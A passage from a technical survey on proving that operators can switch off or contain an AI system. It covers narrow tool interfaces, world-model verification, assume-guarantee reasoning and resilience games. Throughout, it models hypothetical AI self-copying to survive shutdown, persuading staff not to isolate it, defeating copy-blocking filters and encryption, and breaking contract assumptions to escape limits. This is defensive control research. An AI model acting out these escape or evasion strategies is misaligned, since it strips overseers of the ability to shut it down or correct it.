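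In a test on 51 such changes, the method certified all 21 that preserved the legitimate sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. A change that preserves these sequences can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sends in an application that sends a report kept every legitimate sequence but also permitted a second send.

### Narrow and wide interfaces

A proof at the interface establishes more when the interface is narrow. Metere reduces every tool call to one of a few declared capabilities or to "outside the declared set". With ten capabilities, there are 11⁸ (about 214 million) sequences of eight calls, and a program can check them all. This check ignores each call's arguments, such as which file it names, so it helps only with claims about which capabilities the AI uses.

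If one of the permitted actions is to run any shell command, the guarantee loses most of its meaning. The policy can still determine whether the AI may use the shell, but because shell commands can start other programs, that one action stands for every program the AI could write. *Flowsh* (2026) warns that even simple commands can have unpredictable effects, and that a good sandbox policy is hard to write because safety depends on which data a task uses and on when and how it uses them.

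*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) therefore recommends narrow interfaces for file writes, network access and other privileged operations. Operating systems already work this way, since almost every attempt to read stored data goes through the same system call. But it isn't always obvious which interfaces are narrow. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, used a language model to label collections of tools as narrow-purpose or general-purpose. Six experts who labelled samples agreed with the model 72% of the time.

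The main practical objection is that narrow interfaces make agents less useful. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Bash All You Need?* with two AI models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The models attempted 174 tasks at a simulated software company and 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law. The interfaces included a fixed set of tools, a shell, and programs that could act only by calling the fixed tools. The ranges below give the average scores of the two models.

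| Interface | Software company | Banking, consulting and law |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tools, called one at a time | 44.9–45.3% | 39.8–41.1% |
| Programs that call the fixed tools | 45.1–52.9% | 37.8–40.1% |
| Shell alone | 67.1–69.4% | 44.6–48.5% |

Programs that call fixed tools suit verification because each call still passes through the interface, and Moon and Varshney's theorem already covers every sequence of actions. But they recovered little of the lost performance. The shell also cost less, at $0.37 per company task with Opus 4.8, compared with $1.20 for the fixed tools.

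Some of the gap at the software company may reflect the particular tools, because that benchmark came without any and Mak and colleagues wrote 60 of their own. The gap was much smaller in professional analysis, so how much an agent loses from a narrow interface depends on the work. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents from agents with a fixed range of tasks, which may need neither the internet nor the ability to run code. An agent with such limited tasks probably loses little from a narrow interface.

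Mak and colleagues recommend the shell where engineers can isolate whatever it runs, and programs that call fixed tools where security or compliance rules require an approved set. Engineers can also combine the two by giving the AI a shell inside a closed machine, with a narrow interface between that machine and everything else. The policy then only has to cover what crosses that interface. Operators who keep playing disconnect use the simplest version of this setup, in which nothing crosses. That version probably wouldn't preserve the shell's full advantage, because the company tasks required the agents to use shared services and talk to coworkers.

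### Following effects beyond the interface

Even a narrow interface does not account for harm that the AI does through what it says. A policy can check who receives a message, but not whether the message is true or what the reader will do next. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation for this reason, and leave them to methods that work on the AI itself. Persuasion can also prevent shutdown. The formula [H]off at 10 means only that isolate would work, so it stays true even if the AI persuades the operators not to use isolate.

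In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose modelling what happens beyond the interface. Their approach has three parts: a world model of how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that provides a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The world model should include every effect the AI could have that matters to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate those effects. They point out that without a world model, one can verify how the AI's outputs relate to its inputs, but not what those outputs lead to.

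The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Each distribution represents chance, and having several in the set represents uncertainty about which one is right. The table for isolate is a simple case that gives a set of possible next states for each human move, without probabilities.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people in the same way, with a set of possible behaviors for each person and a verifier that checks the specification against all of them. A model could then include the AI's messages by listing how a reader might react, such as following the advice, ignoring it or passing it on. But if the set contains every possible reaction, a message could lead to almost anything, and the verifier can prove as little as it could for an AI with a move to every state. A useful model has to exclude some reactions,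 and the engineer needs evidence for excluding them.

The specification is difficult too. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

The world may be too complex to model accurately enough, but Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. The model can also include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property the verifier has proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound falls quickly over long periods. If ε is 0.001, it is about 37% after 1,000 steps.

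Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues, which keeps n small. They also suggest monitoring the AI for signs that the world model is wrong, and disabling the AI or handing over to a backup system if any appear. That safeguard works only if someone can still switch the AI off after the world model has failed, which is itself an ability claim.

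## Proving a guarantee from stated assumptions about the AI

At state 10, isolate switches the AI off because cutting the power makes m 0 and x cannot change while the link is closed. These two rules are assumptions, which are explicit conditions on the AI's moves or surroundings that the guarantee depends on. Assume-guarantee reasoning is a method for proving claims that rest on such conditions. The engineer proves that a component succeeds if its surroundings satisfy a condition, proves separately that the surroundings satisfy it, and combines the two results.

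For a single step, let E be a condition on the AI's moves. The argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

1. H has a move that leads to φ against every AI move that satisfies E.
2. Every move of the real AI satisfies E.
3. Therefore [H]φ is true of the real system.

The conclusion follows because all the real AI's moves are among those that H's move works against. A model checker can determine whether premise 1 holds without any information about the AI except E. The possibility of unlisted moves affects only premise 2.

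### Splitting a proof between agents

Computer scientists first used this method for claims about all runs of a system. Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023), in *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, extended it to ability claims. Their motive was speed. Instead of checking one large combined model, they wanted to check each agent against a small stand-in for the others. They use three building blocks:

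- A module describes one agent. It has states, variables that the agent sets, input variables that it reads from other agents, and transitions that can depend on those inputs.
- A repertoire gives the agent's choices in each state. A choice is a set of transitions, so an agent may be able to narrow down what it does next without settling it completely.
- An assumption is a module with some states marked as accepting. A run counts only if it visits accepting states infinitely often, so an assumption can require that something keeps happening as well as that something never happens.

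One agent may act while the others do nothing, so "the next state" has no clear meaning, and Mikulski and colleagues leave it out of their formulas. An agent's strategy can depend only on the agent's own states, so operators in such a model could not react to a copy of the AI unless something in their own module recorded the copy.

The first rule concerns a coalition C in which each member i has a goal ψᵢ. It has two premises:

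1. Each member i has a strategy that achieves ψᵢ whenever its surroundings behave as an assumption Aᵢ allows.
2. The agents near i do behave as Aᵢ allows, once we ignore repeated states and variables that Aᵢ doesn't mention.

C therefore has a joint strategy that achieves all the goals in the full system. "Near" means connected by at most k links, where two agents are linked if one reads a variable that the other sets.

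The rule is sound, meaning it never proves a false claim. If each member plays its strategy from premise 1, its real neighbours do only what the assumption allows, so every goal comes true. An earlier paper, *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2022), connects this to over-approximation, where a strategy that succeeds in a less predictable environment also succeeds in the real one.

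The rule is incomplete, however, because it cannot prove every true claim. Mikulski and colleagues show this with two trains that share a tunnel. Each train is waiting, in the tunnel or away. A controller turns a light green for a waiting train, and back to red once that train is away. A train can enter or leave the tunnel only while the light is green for it. Two claims are true here:

- the trains can together ensure that the light turns green for each of them again and again;
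- the trains can together ensure that each of them uses the tunnel again and again.

The same joint strategy achieves both. After each trip, a train stays away until the light is green for the other train.

The rule proves the claim about the light. The proof assumes that the light keeps alternating between red and one of the greens. Train 2 alone can then ensure that the light keeps turning green for train 1, by staying away until it does. Train 1 can do the same for train 2, and the rule combines the two results.

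The claim about the tunnel doesn't split in this way. Train 1 cannot ensure its own trips, because the light might only ever turn green for train 2. Train 2 could prevent that by staying away. But a member's goal may mention only variables within its own reach, and train 1's position is outside train 2's reach.

A second rule lets the engineer divide the coalition into groups, each with a joint strategy and an assumption about its surroundings. With both trains in one group, the claim about the tunnel becomes provable. This rule is also sound, and Mikulski and colleagues prove that it is complete in a weak sense, meaning that every true claim of the right form can be proved with some choice of groups and assumptions. But their completeness proof puts the whole coalition into one group and uses the full model of its opponents as the assumption, which leaves the original problem unchanged.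 So the theorem doesn't guarantee that an easier proof exists.

How much computation this approach saves depends on the size of the assumptions. For strategies without memory, the check is PSPACE-complete in the size of the coalition's modules, the assumptions and the formula. An assumption can be exponentially smaller than the agents it stands for, but if it is as large as the rest of the system, it doesn't reduce the computation.

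### Robots and voters

Mikulski and colleagues tested both rules on robots that carry packages from a production line to a storage area. The first claim was that the robots can keep their energy above zero until at least one package arrives. They guessed that the first robot could deliver a package alone, so they split the claim into "robot 1 can deliver a package" and "each other robot can keep its energy above zero".

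They tried a direct search for strategies and a faster approximation that sometimes gives no answer. The times below are for the approximation.

| Robots, locations, starting energy | States, whole model | States, split proof | Time, whole model | Time, split proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 8,170 | 1,356 | 0.6 s, no answer | under 0.01 s |
| 2, 3, 3 | 110,000 | 9,116 | 13 s, no answer | 0.5 s |
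| 3, 2, 2 | 550,000 | 27,000 | timed out | 3 s |
| 3, 3, 3 | out of memory | 440,000 | – | 58 s |
| 4, 2, 2 | out of memory | 520,000 | – | timed out |

Splitting also let the approximation give an answer where it had given none before, because it works well for single agents and poorly for coalitions. The direct search took less than 0.01 seconds on every split proof except the last.

In the second experiment, the robots might lack the energy to reach the storage area alone, so they had to work in pairs. Checking the whole model ran out of memory with four robots. The split proof worked with six robots, with 580,000 states and a direct search of 0.36 seconds, but timed out with eight. The approximation gave no answer even after the split, because a pair is still a coalition.

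The 2022 paper used a voting scenario in which a coercer may punish voters after they show or hide their votes. The property to prove was that voter 1 can ensure she is never punished unless she voted for candidate 1. The assumption replaced the coercer with a simpler one who waits only for voter 1's report. With five voters, the whole model had 6.4 million states and the check hit its two-hour limit, while the split proof used 55,200 states and took 8 seconds. With seven voters, both checks timed out.

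In each case the researchers knew the system well enough to find a good split and a good assumption. Mikulski and colleagues call this the main challenge in applying their method.

### When one component has no model

In all these experiments, the researchers had written the modules of the agents that premise 2 was about, so they could design each assumption to cover what the neighbouring agents do. For the operators, the neighbouring agent is the AI, and nobody has its module. A module written from the list of known moves would lack any move missing from the list.

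The evidence for premise 2 therefore has to come from outside the model. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) explains the role of such evidence by distinguishing a guarantee about a model from one about the deployed system. If the model has the property, and the assumption is true of the model and the real system taken together, then the real system has the property. If the assumption is false, the guarantee applies only to the model.

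Li and colleagues require that an assumption be both satisfiable and falsifiable. They excluded statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably" from their survey because no observation could count as a violation, and the same is true of "the AI behaves reasonably."

Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers on systems that combine software with physical machinery and found 423 assumptions, which the papers rarely stated in a precise and testable form. More than half of the labels they gave these assumptions concerned the model itself, for instance whether it was accurate enough. Explicit assumptions about sensing, timing and human behaviour were much less common. If AI safety proofs follow the same pattern, they will be more explicit about the mathematics than about hardware and staff.

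For isolate, the evidence has at least three sources:

- **Hardware.** The breaker removes all power from the main machine, and no battery takes over.
- **Interface.** The link switch interrupts every connection through which the AI could reach another computer, which is a case of effect exclusivity.
- **Institutions.** Nobody carries a drive with the AI's files to another machine while the link is closed.

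The last condition is easy to miss because the rule "a closed link keeps x fixed" doesn't mention people, but the rule becomes false if a technician makes a backup by hand and starts it elsewhere. This condition is also the hardest to secure. An engineer can test a breaker by pulling it and measuring the voltage, and can trace the cables. Enforcing staff rules takes logs and supervision, and an AI that can send messages might persuade a technician to break them.

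### The weakest sufficient assumption

An assumption that allows fewer AI moves makes premise 1 easier to prove and premise 2 harder. A natural goal is the weakest sufficient assumption, the one that allows the most moves while premise 1 stays true.

In the operators' model, a new AI move at state 10 has one entry for each of the operators' actions (wait, cut and isolate). Each entry can be any of four states, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible moves. If the AI's list already contains copy, cut no longer guarantees off. [H]off then still holds after a new move is added exactly when that move's entry for isolate is 00, which is true of 4 × 4 = 16 of the 64 moves.

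| Assumption about new AI moves at 10 | Moves allowed | Allowed moves that break [H]off |
|---|---|---|
| none | 64 | 48 |
| cutting the power makes m 0 | 16 | 8 |
| a closed link keeps x fixed | 32 | 16 |
| both rules | 8 | 0 |
| isolate leads to 00 | 16 | 0 |

Neither rule is sufficient alone, but together they exclude every harmful move. The last row gives the weakest sufficient assumption, "isolate leads to 00", but it doesn't help because it restates the conclusion. To check it, the engineer would already have to know that isolate switches the AI off whatever the AI does.

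The two rules exclude 8 harmless moves, such as one that keeps the main machine running after a cut but not after isolate. In return, the engineer can check each rule separately, without a theory of what the AI might try. Here, how an assumption is divided matters more than how strong it is. If the engineer applied the breaker rule only to isolate, the two rules would allow the same 16 moves as the last row. They would still be more useful than "isolate works", because one person could test the breaker and another the link.

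In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) study reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of a program that must meet a specification however its environment behaves. When no program can do this, they look for an assumption about the environment under which one can. They found that there is sometimes no single weakest assumption.

In one example, the program controls a signal that it must either keep high until input 1 arrives or keep low until input 2 arrives. It can succeed if it knows that input 1 will arrive or if it knows that input 2 will. But it may fail if it knows only that one of them will arrive, because it has to choose between high and low without knowing which input to expect.

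The operators face the same problem if copy is not on the list. Cut and isolate then both work against every listed move. The assumptions "cut leads to 00" and "isolate leads to 00" are each sufficient, and each allows 16 moves. The weaker assumption that every new move leaves at least one of the two working allows 28 moves, each harmless by itself, but it is not sufficient. One new move might defeat cut and another might defeat isolate, and the operators would have to choose between cut and isolate without knowing which move the AI will make.

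An assumption can also be so strong that it leads to a bad design. In another example from Chatterjee and colleagues, a program must eventually grant every request but must not grant anything in the step after a cancel signal. An environment that always cancels makes this impossible. Assuming that nobody ever cancels makes it possible, but a program built on that assumption would ignore the cancel signal. In the same way, assuming that the AI never copies itself makes cut sufficient, and engineers who accept that assumption have no reason to install a switch on the link.

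In *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023) look for an assumption that meets three conditions, rather than for the weakest assumption. It must be sufficient, the environment must be able to keep it whatever the system does, and it must be permissive, meaning that it excludes no run in which the goal comes true. For games on finite graphs, their algorithm finds such assumptions in time proportional to at most the fourth power of the number of positions. Finding a smallest set of fairness conditions in the sense of Chatterjee and colleagues is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

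The rules about the breaker and the link are not permissive, because they exclude a run in which a cut fails and a later isolate succeeds, even though the AI ends up off in that run. Permissiveness matters most when engineers have not yet designed the other component and want to keep every way of cooperating open. For an AI that already exists, being able to check the assumption matters more.

### Assumptions that nothing can satisfy

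Suppose one document states that cutting the power makes m 0, and another states that a backup battery keeps the main machine running for at least one step after any loss of power. If an engineer adopts both as assumptions, the entry for cut at 10 would need m to be both 0 and 1, so every AI move there is excluded. Premise 1 is then true for every φ, because there is no AI move left to test. The engineer has "proved" that the operators can switch the AI off, but could also prove that they can make it run forever.

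To prevent this, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues define an assumption as a nonempty set of environment strategies in *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018). They note that if the set were empty, every agent strategy would achieve every goal. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) uses a similar condition for agents built on language models. Each contract pairs an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee about the agent's tool calls, and is compatible only if at least one environment can satisfy the assumption.

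A concurrent game structure must give every agent at least one move in each state, so a tool that builds the model from the two contradictory documents should report an error at 10. A tool that instead takes the assumption as the first half of an "if … then" formula may give no warning.

A satisfiable assumption can still be false, and engineers can catch some false ones with little effort by testing them against the moves they already know. The rules about the breaker and the link allow the moves work, ask and copy. If the AI has copied itself in a test, an assumption that excludes copy is satisfiable but false.

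### Assumptions that a player can make false

The formula "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds" is also true when the assumption fails, so a player who can make the assumption fail can satisfy the formula without delivering the guarantee. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare this to a coach who promises to win a match provided that no player gets injured, and then injures a player.

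In one formal example, a system must grant every request in the next step, assuming that requests never stop coming and that no request is repeated before a grant. The system can meet this specification by never granting anything, because after the first request the environment must either repeat it too early or stop making requests, and both violate the assumption.

The same could happen with a program that controls an AI's power and storage. Suppose its specification is "if the AI eventually saves its work, then the AI is eventually off". The program can give the AI no disk space. The AI then never saves its work, so the specification is met even though the AI runs forever.

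The simplest of several proposed remedies is to swap the roles and check whether the environment has a strategy that satisfies the assumption whatever the system does. Chatterjee and colleagues, Aminof and colleagues, and Anand and colleagues all require such a strategy. The assumption about saving fails this test because the AI cannot save its work if the program withholds the disk. Bloem and colleagues consider the requirement rather strong, since it rules out assumptions that a well-behaved system would never stop the environment from satisfying.

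Other remedies apply to GR(1), a restricted kind of specification for which synthesis is much faster than in general. Under its strict reading, a system must keep its safety guarantees at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption. A safety condition is one that a finite run can violate, such as "grant in the next step". The strict reading therefore blocks the trick of never granting. But if the system only has to grant each request eventually, no finite run violates the guarantee, and Bloem and colleagues show that the trick works again.

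Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, call a specification non-well-separated if a system can avoid meeting its guarantees by preventing the environment from keeping the assumptions. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, test for this in programs that supervise robots by replacing the system's goal with an impossible one. If the system can still win from some reachable state, it can do so only by forcing the environment to break an assumption. Their tool can also find a minimal set of assumptions responsible.

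Conner and colleagues treat the result as a warning and audit each finished strategy separately. Some strategies that formally met their specifications still entered loops from which the robot could never reach its goal. They compared several methods of specifying what should happen after a failed action, using six models ranging from a coffee maker to a small drone. Only one of these methods produced usable supervisors in every comparison.

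A designer can also keep a flawed specification and construct a system that doesn't exploit it. In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert construct controllers that never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, even where they could. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) likewise requires that the environment always have a way to satisfy its assumptions.

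These remedies all stop the system from sabotaging its environment. If the operators are the system and the AI is the environment, the remedies ensure that the AI can keep the assumption. A shutdown guarantee needs more, because the AI must be unable to break the assumption. If ψ is the assumption, the role-swapping test checks whether ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ holds, which means that the AI has a strategy that keeps ψ true. Premise 2 requires ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ψ, which means that ψ is true on every run. "The AI never copies itself" passes the role-swapping test because the AI can always choose work, but ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ψ fails because the AI can also choose copy.

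Aminof and colleagues describe a related choice between two readings of a conditional guarantee. Under the first, weaker reading, the agent must succeed only against environment strategies that are certain to keep the assumption. Under the second, stronger reading, it must succeed on every run where the assumption holds, even if the environment's strategy could have broken it. The two readings accept different strategies, but if the environment can enforce the assumption, a strategy that meets the weaker reading exists exactly when one that meets the stronger reading does. Operators can then ask for the stronger reading without making a solvable problem unsolvable. They should do so because an AI that follows a rule today may not be certain to follow it tomorrow.

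The problem can also arise when the AI is the system. In an example from the paper on contracts for language-model agents, a contract requires an agent to keep refunds within an authorized limit, assuming that a policy service supplies valid authorization information. If the agent can overload that service, it can make the assumption false, and the contract no longer requires it to respect the limit. An engineer can avoid this by adding a rule for when the service fails, such as "no refunds while the service is down".

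Operators need such rules too, because an implication doesn't specify what should happen once its assumption has failed. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes at a time. When too many arrive, a program built only to satisfy the implication may stop serving planes altogether. Stating the two rules separately limits the damage for the operators. If someone discovers a second connection, isolate no longer guarantees off, but the breaker rule still guarantees that the main machine stops.

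### Assuming that the AI pursues a known goal

The rules about the breaker and the link limit what the AI can do. An engineer might instead assume something about what the AI wants, and require the operators' strategy to work only against an AI that pursues its goal sensibly. Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur (2015) formalize this idea as a method in *Assume-Admissible Synthesis*.

One of a player's strategies dominates another if it achieves the player's objective in every case where the other does, and in at least one more. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. In assume-admissible synthesis, each player looks for an admissible strategy that achieves its objective against all admissible strategies of the others.

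Brenguier and colleagues illustrate the method with a scheduler and a device driver that requests two tasks. The scheduler must run each task by a deadline and never run both at once. The driver must keep requesting both tasks but must not repeat a request before the scheduler has granted it. Neither can guarantee its objective against every opponent, because the driver fails if the scheduler grants nothing, and the scheduler fails if the driver constantly requests both tasks.

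Several older methods accept a solution in which both players follow an exact script and, as soon as one deviates, try to make each other fail, which is a poor design for an operating system. Under the assume-admissible method, the driver's admissible strategies are exactly those that follow its own rules, and the scheduler has a strategy that works against all of them. Any solution one player chooses works with any solution the other chooses, so they don't need to consult each other.

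The method also avoids the coach's trick when players cannot enforce their objectives alone. A strategy that ruins the other player's objective does not help a player unless it also achieves the player's own.

To compare this with physical limits, take the operators' model with copy on the AI's list, and consider two possible goals for the AI.

| What the engineer assumes about the AI | Does cut work at 10? | Does isolate work at 10? |
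|---|---|---|
| its goal is that no copy ever exists | yes | yes |
| its goal is to keep running somewhere | no | yes |
| only the rules about the breaker and the link | no | yes |

If the AI's goal is that no copy ever exists, it can guarantee this by never choosing copy. Every strategy that risks a copy is then dominated, so the operators can rely on cut. If its goal is to keep running somewhere, copying at once dominates waiting, because the copy survives a later cut. Isolate works in every row, so operators who have it don't need to know the AI's goal.

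Assuming a goal does not account for unlisted moves either. Suppose the AI wants to keep running, but the engineer has listed only work and ask. Neither move affects whether the AI runs, so no strategy dominates another, and cut works against all of them. The engineer concludes that an AI with this goal is safe to cut. Once copy is added to the list, copying becomes the AI's best choice. The assumption about the goal is true in both cases, but the goal makes the missing move more dangerous because it gives the AI a reason to copy itself.

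Brenguier and colleagues' objectives are written specifications, which is reasonable for a device driver. But training an AI doesn't produce a written statement of its goal, and test results that fit one goal usually fit others too. The method also assumes that players never choose dominated strategies, so its guarantee doesn't cover an AI that harms its own goal by mistake.

Physical limits can't always replace assumptions about the AI's goals. A breaker that can stop an AI can't make it answer a question truthfully or finish a task. If the operators' plan depends on the AI's help, the proof needs an assumption about what the AI will do as well as about what it can't do. For example, operators who want to find and remove a copy at 11 may need the AI to tell them where the copy is.

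## Bounding unlisted moves by cost or number

A proof that relies on the rules about the breaker and the link gives no guarantee if even one AI move breaks them. An engineer who expects the model to be incomplete can instead allow unlisted moves but limit their number or cost. The guarantee then holds as long as the AI stays within the limit.

### Games with disturbances

Dallal, Neider and Tabuada proposed counting such moves in games about controllers for physical machines. Their method covered safety requirements, which rule out some bad state. In *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (2017), Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann extended it to a much wider range of goals. They point out that engineers often lack a full model of a controller's environment, and that an action can have an unintended result, such as when an actuator fails. If the environment could cause such failures at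 will, it could use them to defeat the controller. It is also hard to model realistically when failures happen. Their games therefore include failures and count how many occur.

Two players, one of them called the controller, move a token through a finite graph. Each position belongs to one player, who chooses the next edge there. Besides ordinary edges, the graph has disturbance edges, which start at the controller's positions and can lead to any position. Whenever the controller chooses an edge, the token may follow a disturbance edge instead. The model includes no assumption about how often this happens.

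If the operators are the controller and the AI is the other player, a disturbance can represent an unlisted AI move, because it takes play to a state that the table doesn't allow. The disturbance also overrides the operators' choice, so it corresponds to an AI move that leads to the same next state in every row. A move such as copy, whose result depends on what the operators do, needs one disturbance edge for each result.

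A strategy is k-resilient from a position if it wins every play from there that has fewer than k disturbances. The resilience value of a position is the highest level of resilience that the controller's strategies can reach from it. Because the definition uses "fewer than", a position with value 3 survives two disturbances but not three. The full scale uses ω, the first infinite number:

| Resilience value | What the controller can survive |
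|---|---|
| 0 | nothing: it cannot guarantee a win even without disturbances |
| k, for k = 1, 2, 3, … | k − 1 disturbances, but not k |
| ω | any finite number of disturbances, but not infinitely many |
| ω + 1 | infinitely many disturbances |

Neider and colleagues illustrate the values with a father who repeatedly asks his daughter Alice to fetch water in a clay jug. If she goes herself, nothing can go wrong, so this strategy survives any number of disturbances. If she sends her brother Bob, her father may get angry. She loses if this happens infinitely often, so the strategy survives any finite number of disturbances. If she sends her younger brother Charlie, he may break the jug, so a single disturbance is enough for her to lose.

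### Two blocks on copying

Suppose the operators want no copy of the AI ever to exist, and the AI has to get past two blocks before it can start one. A filter stops its files from leaving the main machine, and encryption makes the files useless without a key that stays in the machine's hardware. No listed move defeats either block, but a single unlisted move can defeat one of them. Once both are gone, the AI can start a copy with a listed move, whatever the operators do in that step.

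Neider, Totzke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games*, describe a simple way to compute the values for a safety requirement:

1. Find every position from which the opponent can force play into a bad state using ordinary edges. These positions have value 0.
2. Add every controller position with a disturbance edge into the set found so far, and then every position from which the opponent can force play into the enlarged set. The new positions have value 1.
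3. Repeat step 2, raising the value by one each time, until it adds nothing. All remaining positions have value ω + 1.

This is the backward loop for ability claims, run on behalf of the AI, with an extra step for disturbances. For the two blocks it gives:

| Position | Resilience value | Unlisted moves survived |
|---|---|---|
| a copy exists | 0 | – |
| no block left | 0 | – |
| one block left | 1 | 0 |
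| both blocks in place | 2 | 1 |

The operators therefore survive one unlisted move but not two. This holds only if the blocks are separate. If a single flaw in the main machine let the AI defeat both at once, a disturbance edge would lead from "both blocks in place" to "no block left", and the value would fall to 1.

Suppose the operators can restore a defeated block in one step. The value is still 2, because a second disturbance can override the repair. But the operators are better off, because two unlisted moves now lead to a copy only if they come one right after the other. Without repairs, they could come at any time during the run. Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann give a similar game, in which two strategies are equally resilient but one allows an undesirable event after a single disturbance and the other only after two in a row. An engineer who compares two procedures by their resilience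 values alone could miss this difference.

The value ω isn't in the table, and it cannot occur for any safety requirement on a finite graph. A run that reaches a bad state does so after finitely many steps, so finitely many disturbances were enough. On infinite graphs, the value can be ω even though no strategy achieves it. For example, if the operators may install any number of separate blocks before the AI starts, they can install enough to survive any given number k of unlisted moves, but no choice survives every finite number. Neider, Totzke and Zimmermann show that this cannot happen if the controller has only finitely many options at each position.

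### Goals that require risk

Operators can sometimes avoid disturbances by staying away from risky positions, for instance by never opening the network link. They can't do so if the AI has to deliver work through that link again and again. The algorithm by Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann covers such goals. It starts by giving value 0 to the positions from which the opponent wins without disturbances, and then alternates two updates:

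- The **disturbance update** gives a position a value of at most k + 1 if it has a disturbance edge to a position with value k.
- The **risk update** gives a position a value of at most k if the opponent can make the controller either lose or visit a position with a value of at most k.

The risk update covers the case where the controller could stay safe forever but would then fail to reach its goal. The values stop changing after at most twice as many updates as there are positions, and every finite value is smaller than the number of positions. From positions that still have no value, the controller can survive any finite number of disturbances. To find which of these positions also let it survive infinitely many, the algorithm solves a "rigged" game in which the opponent decides at each of the controller's positions whether a disturbance happens.

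Accounting for disturbances in this way takes little more computation than ignoring them. The algorithm works by solving ordinary games, and the number it solves is proportional to the number of positions. A broad class of goals over time can be reduced to a standard form called parity games. The algorithm solves these in quasipolynomial time, which is slightly more than polynomial and matched the best known bound for ordinary parity games in 2017. The best strategy in a parity game depends only on the current position, so the operators' plan can still be a table with one move per state. For some goals the controller needs memory even without disturbances. The strategy the algorithm produces then needs no more memory than the ordinary strategies it combines, unless the goal depends on how the run began, in which case the strategy can be unnecessarily large.

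Infinite graphs are much harder. For recursive programs, Neider, Totzke and Zimmermann's method can take triply exponential time. They suggest using it, for example, to find out how many exceptions such a program can tolerate while still meeting its specification.

### When the AI chooses the moment

Both papers treat disturbances as rare, unintended events, such as a robot arm failing to grab an object. An AI might instead save its unlisted moves for the worst possible moment. This makes no difference when the number of disturbances has a finite limit, because a k-resilient strategy already has to win every play with fewer than k disturbances, whatever their timing.

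Neider, Totzke and Zimmermann prove that the controller has a k-resilient strategy exactly when it wins a game in which the opponent controls the disturbances but loses as soon as it has used k of them. The guarantee for the two blocks therefore also holds against a hostile AI that makes at most one unlisted move.

An engineer can run the same check with an ordinary ATL tool by recording in each state how many unlisted moves the AI has left. While this count is above zero, the AI has an extra move that defeats a block and lowers the count by one. With both blocks in place, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G¬copied is true if the AI has one unlisted move left and false if it has two. A limit of r moves makes the model r + 1 times as large.

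Huang and colleagues had earlier given the opponent control of similar "error edges" in concurrent games. According to Neider and colleagues, that approach handles only safety requirements and needs a separate computation for each limit.

### Budgets for changing the graph

Counting unlisted moves treats them all as equally hard. *On Angels and Demons* (Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann, 2026) instead gives each change to the model its own cost. Its models are graphs in which every state has at least one outgoing edge. Each ordered pair of states has a positive whole-number cost for adding or removing the edge from the first state to the second. A traveller moves along the edges, a demon removes edges and an angel adds them. In each step, the graph changes before the traveller moves.

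They define three logics:

- In **Strategic Deconstruction Logic**, a formula states that the demon has a strategy within budget n that makes ψ true whatever route the traveller takes.
- In **Strategic Construction Logic**, a formula makes the same statement about the angel.
- In **Strategic Update Logic**, the demon and the angel act at the same time, each with a budget. A formula can state what one of them can ensure against the other, what they can ensure together, or what is true whatever both do.

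The budgets apply to each step, not to the whole run. A demon with budget 1 can remove an edge of cost 1 in every step, and the edges stay removed unless an angel restores them. Suppose the traveller has to walk through three states in a row, and the last has four exits, only one of them safe. If every edge costs 1, the demon can remove one unsafe exit in each of the three steps, so the traveller has to leave by the safe one. If there were a fifth exit and it was also unsafe, the traveller could still leave by one unsafe exit.

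The answer for the four exits would be different in obstruction logic, which Catta, Leneutre and Malvone designed for attack graphs in cybersecurity. In this logic, blocked edges come back after each move of the traveller, so a demon with budget 1 can block only one exit at the moment of choice. Such a demon can represent a defence that briefly blocks access, but not one that permanently removes a vulnerable route. Two extensions keep the changes temporary. *Obstruction Alternating-time Temporal Logic* adds a demon to a system in which the other agents act as usual, and *A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models* (2025) adds real time.

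Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann illustrate their logics with access control. A user starts at a login state. A wrong password leads to an error state with no way out, and the right one leads to a server module, from which the user can reach an administration module. They show what each player can achieve:

- A security engineer, acting as the demon with budget 2, can remove the routes to the administration module one after another. A user who isn't already there never gets in.
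- An angel with budget 1 can add an edge from the error state back to the login state. The user can then leave the error state but may choose to stay.
- A user in the administration module can stay there as long as the angel adds nothing. If the angel and the demon cooperate, the angel adds a way out, the demon then removes the option of staying, and the user has to leave.
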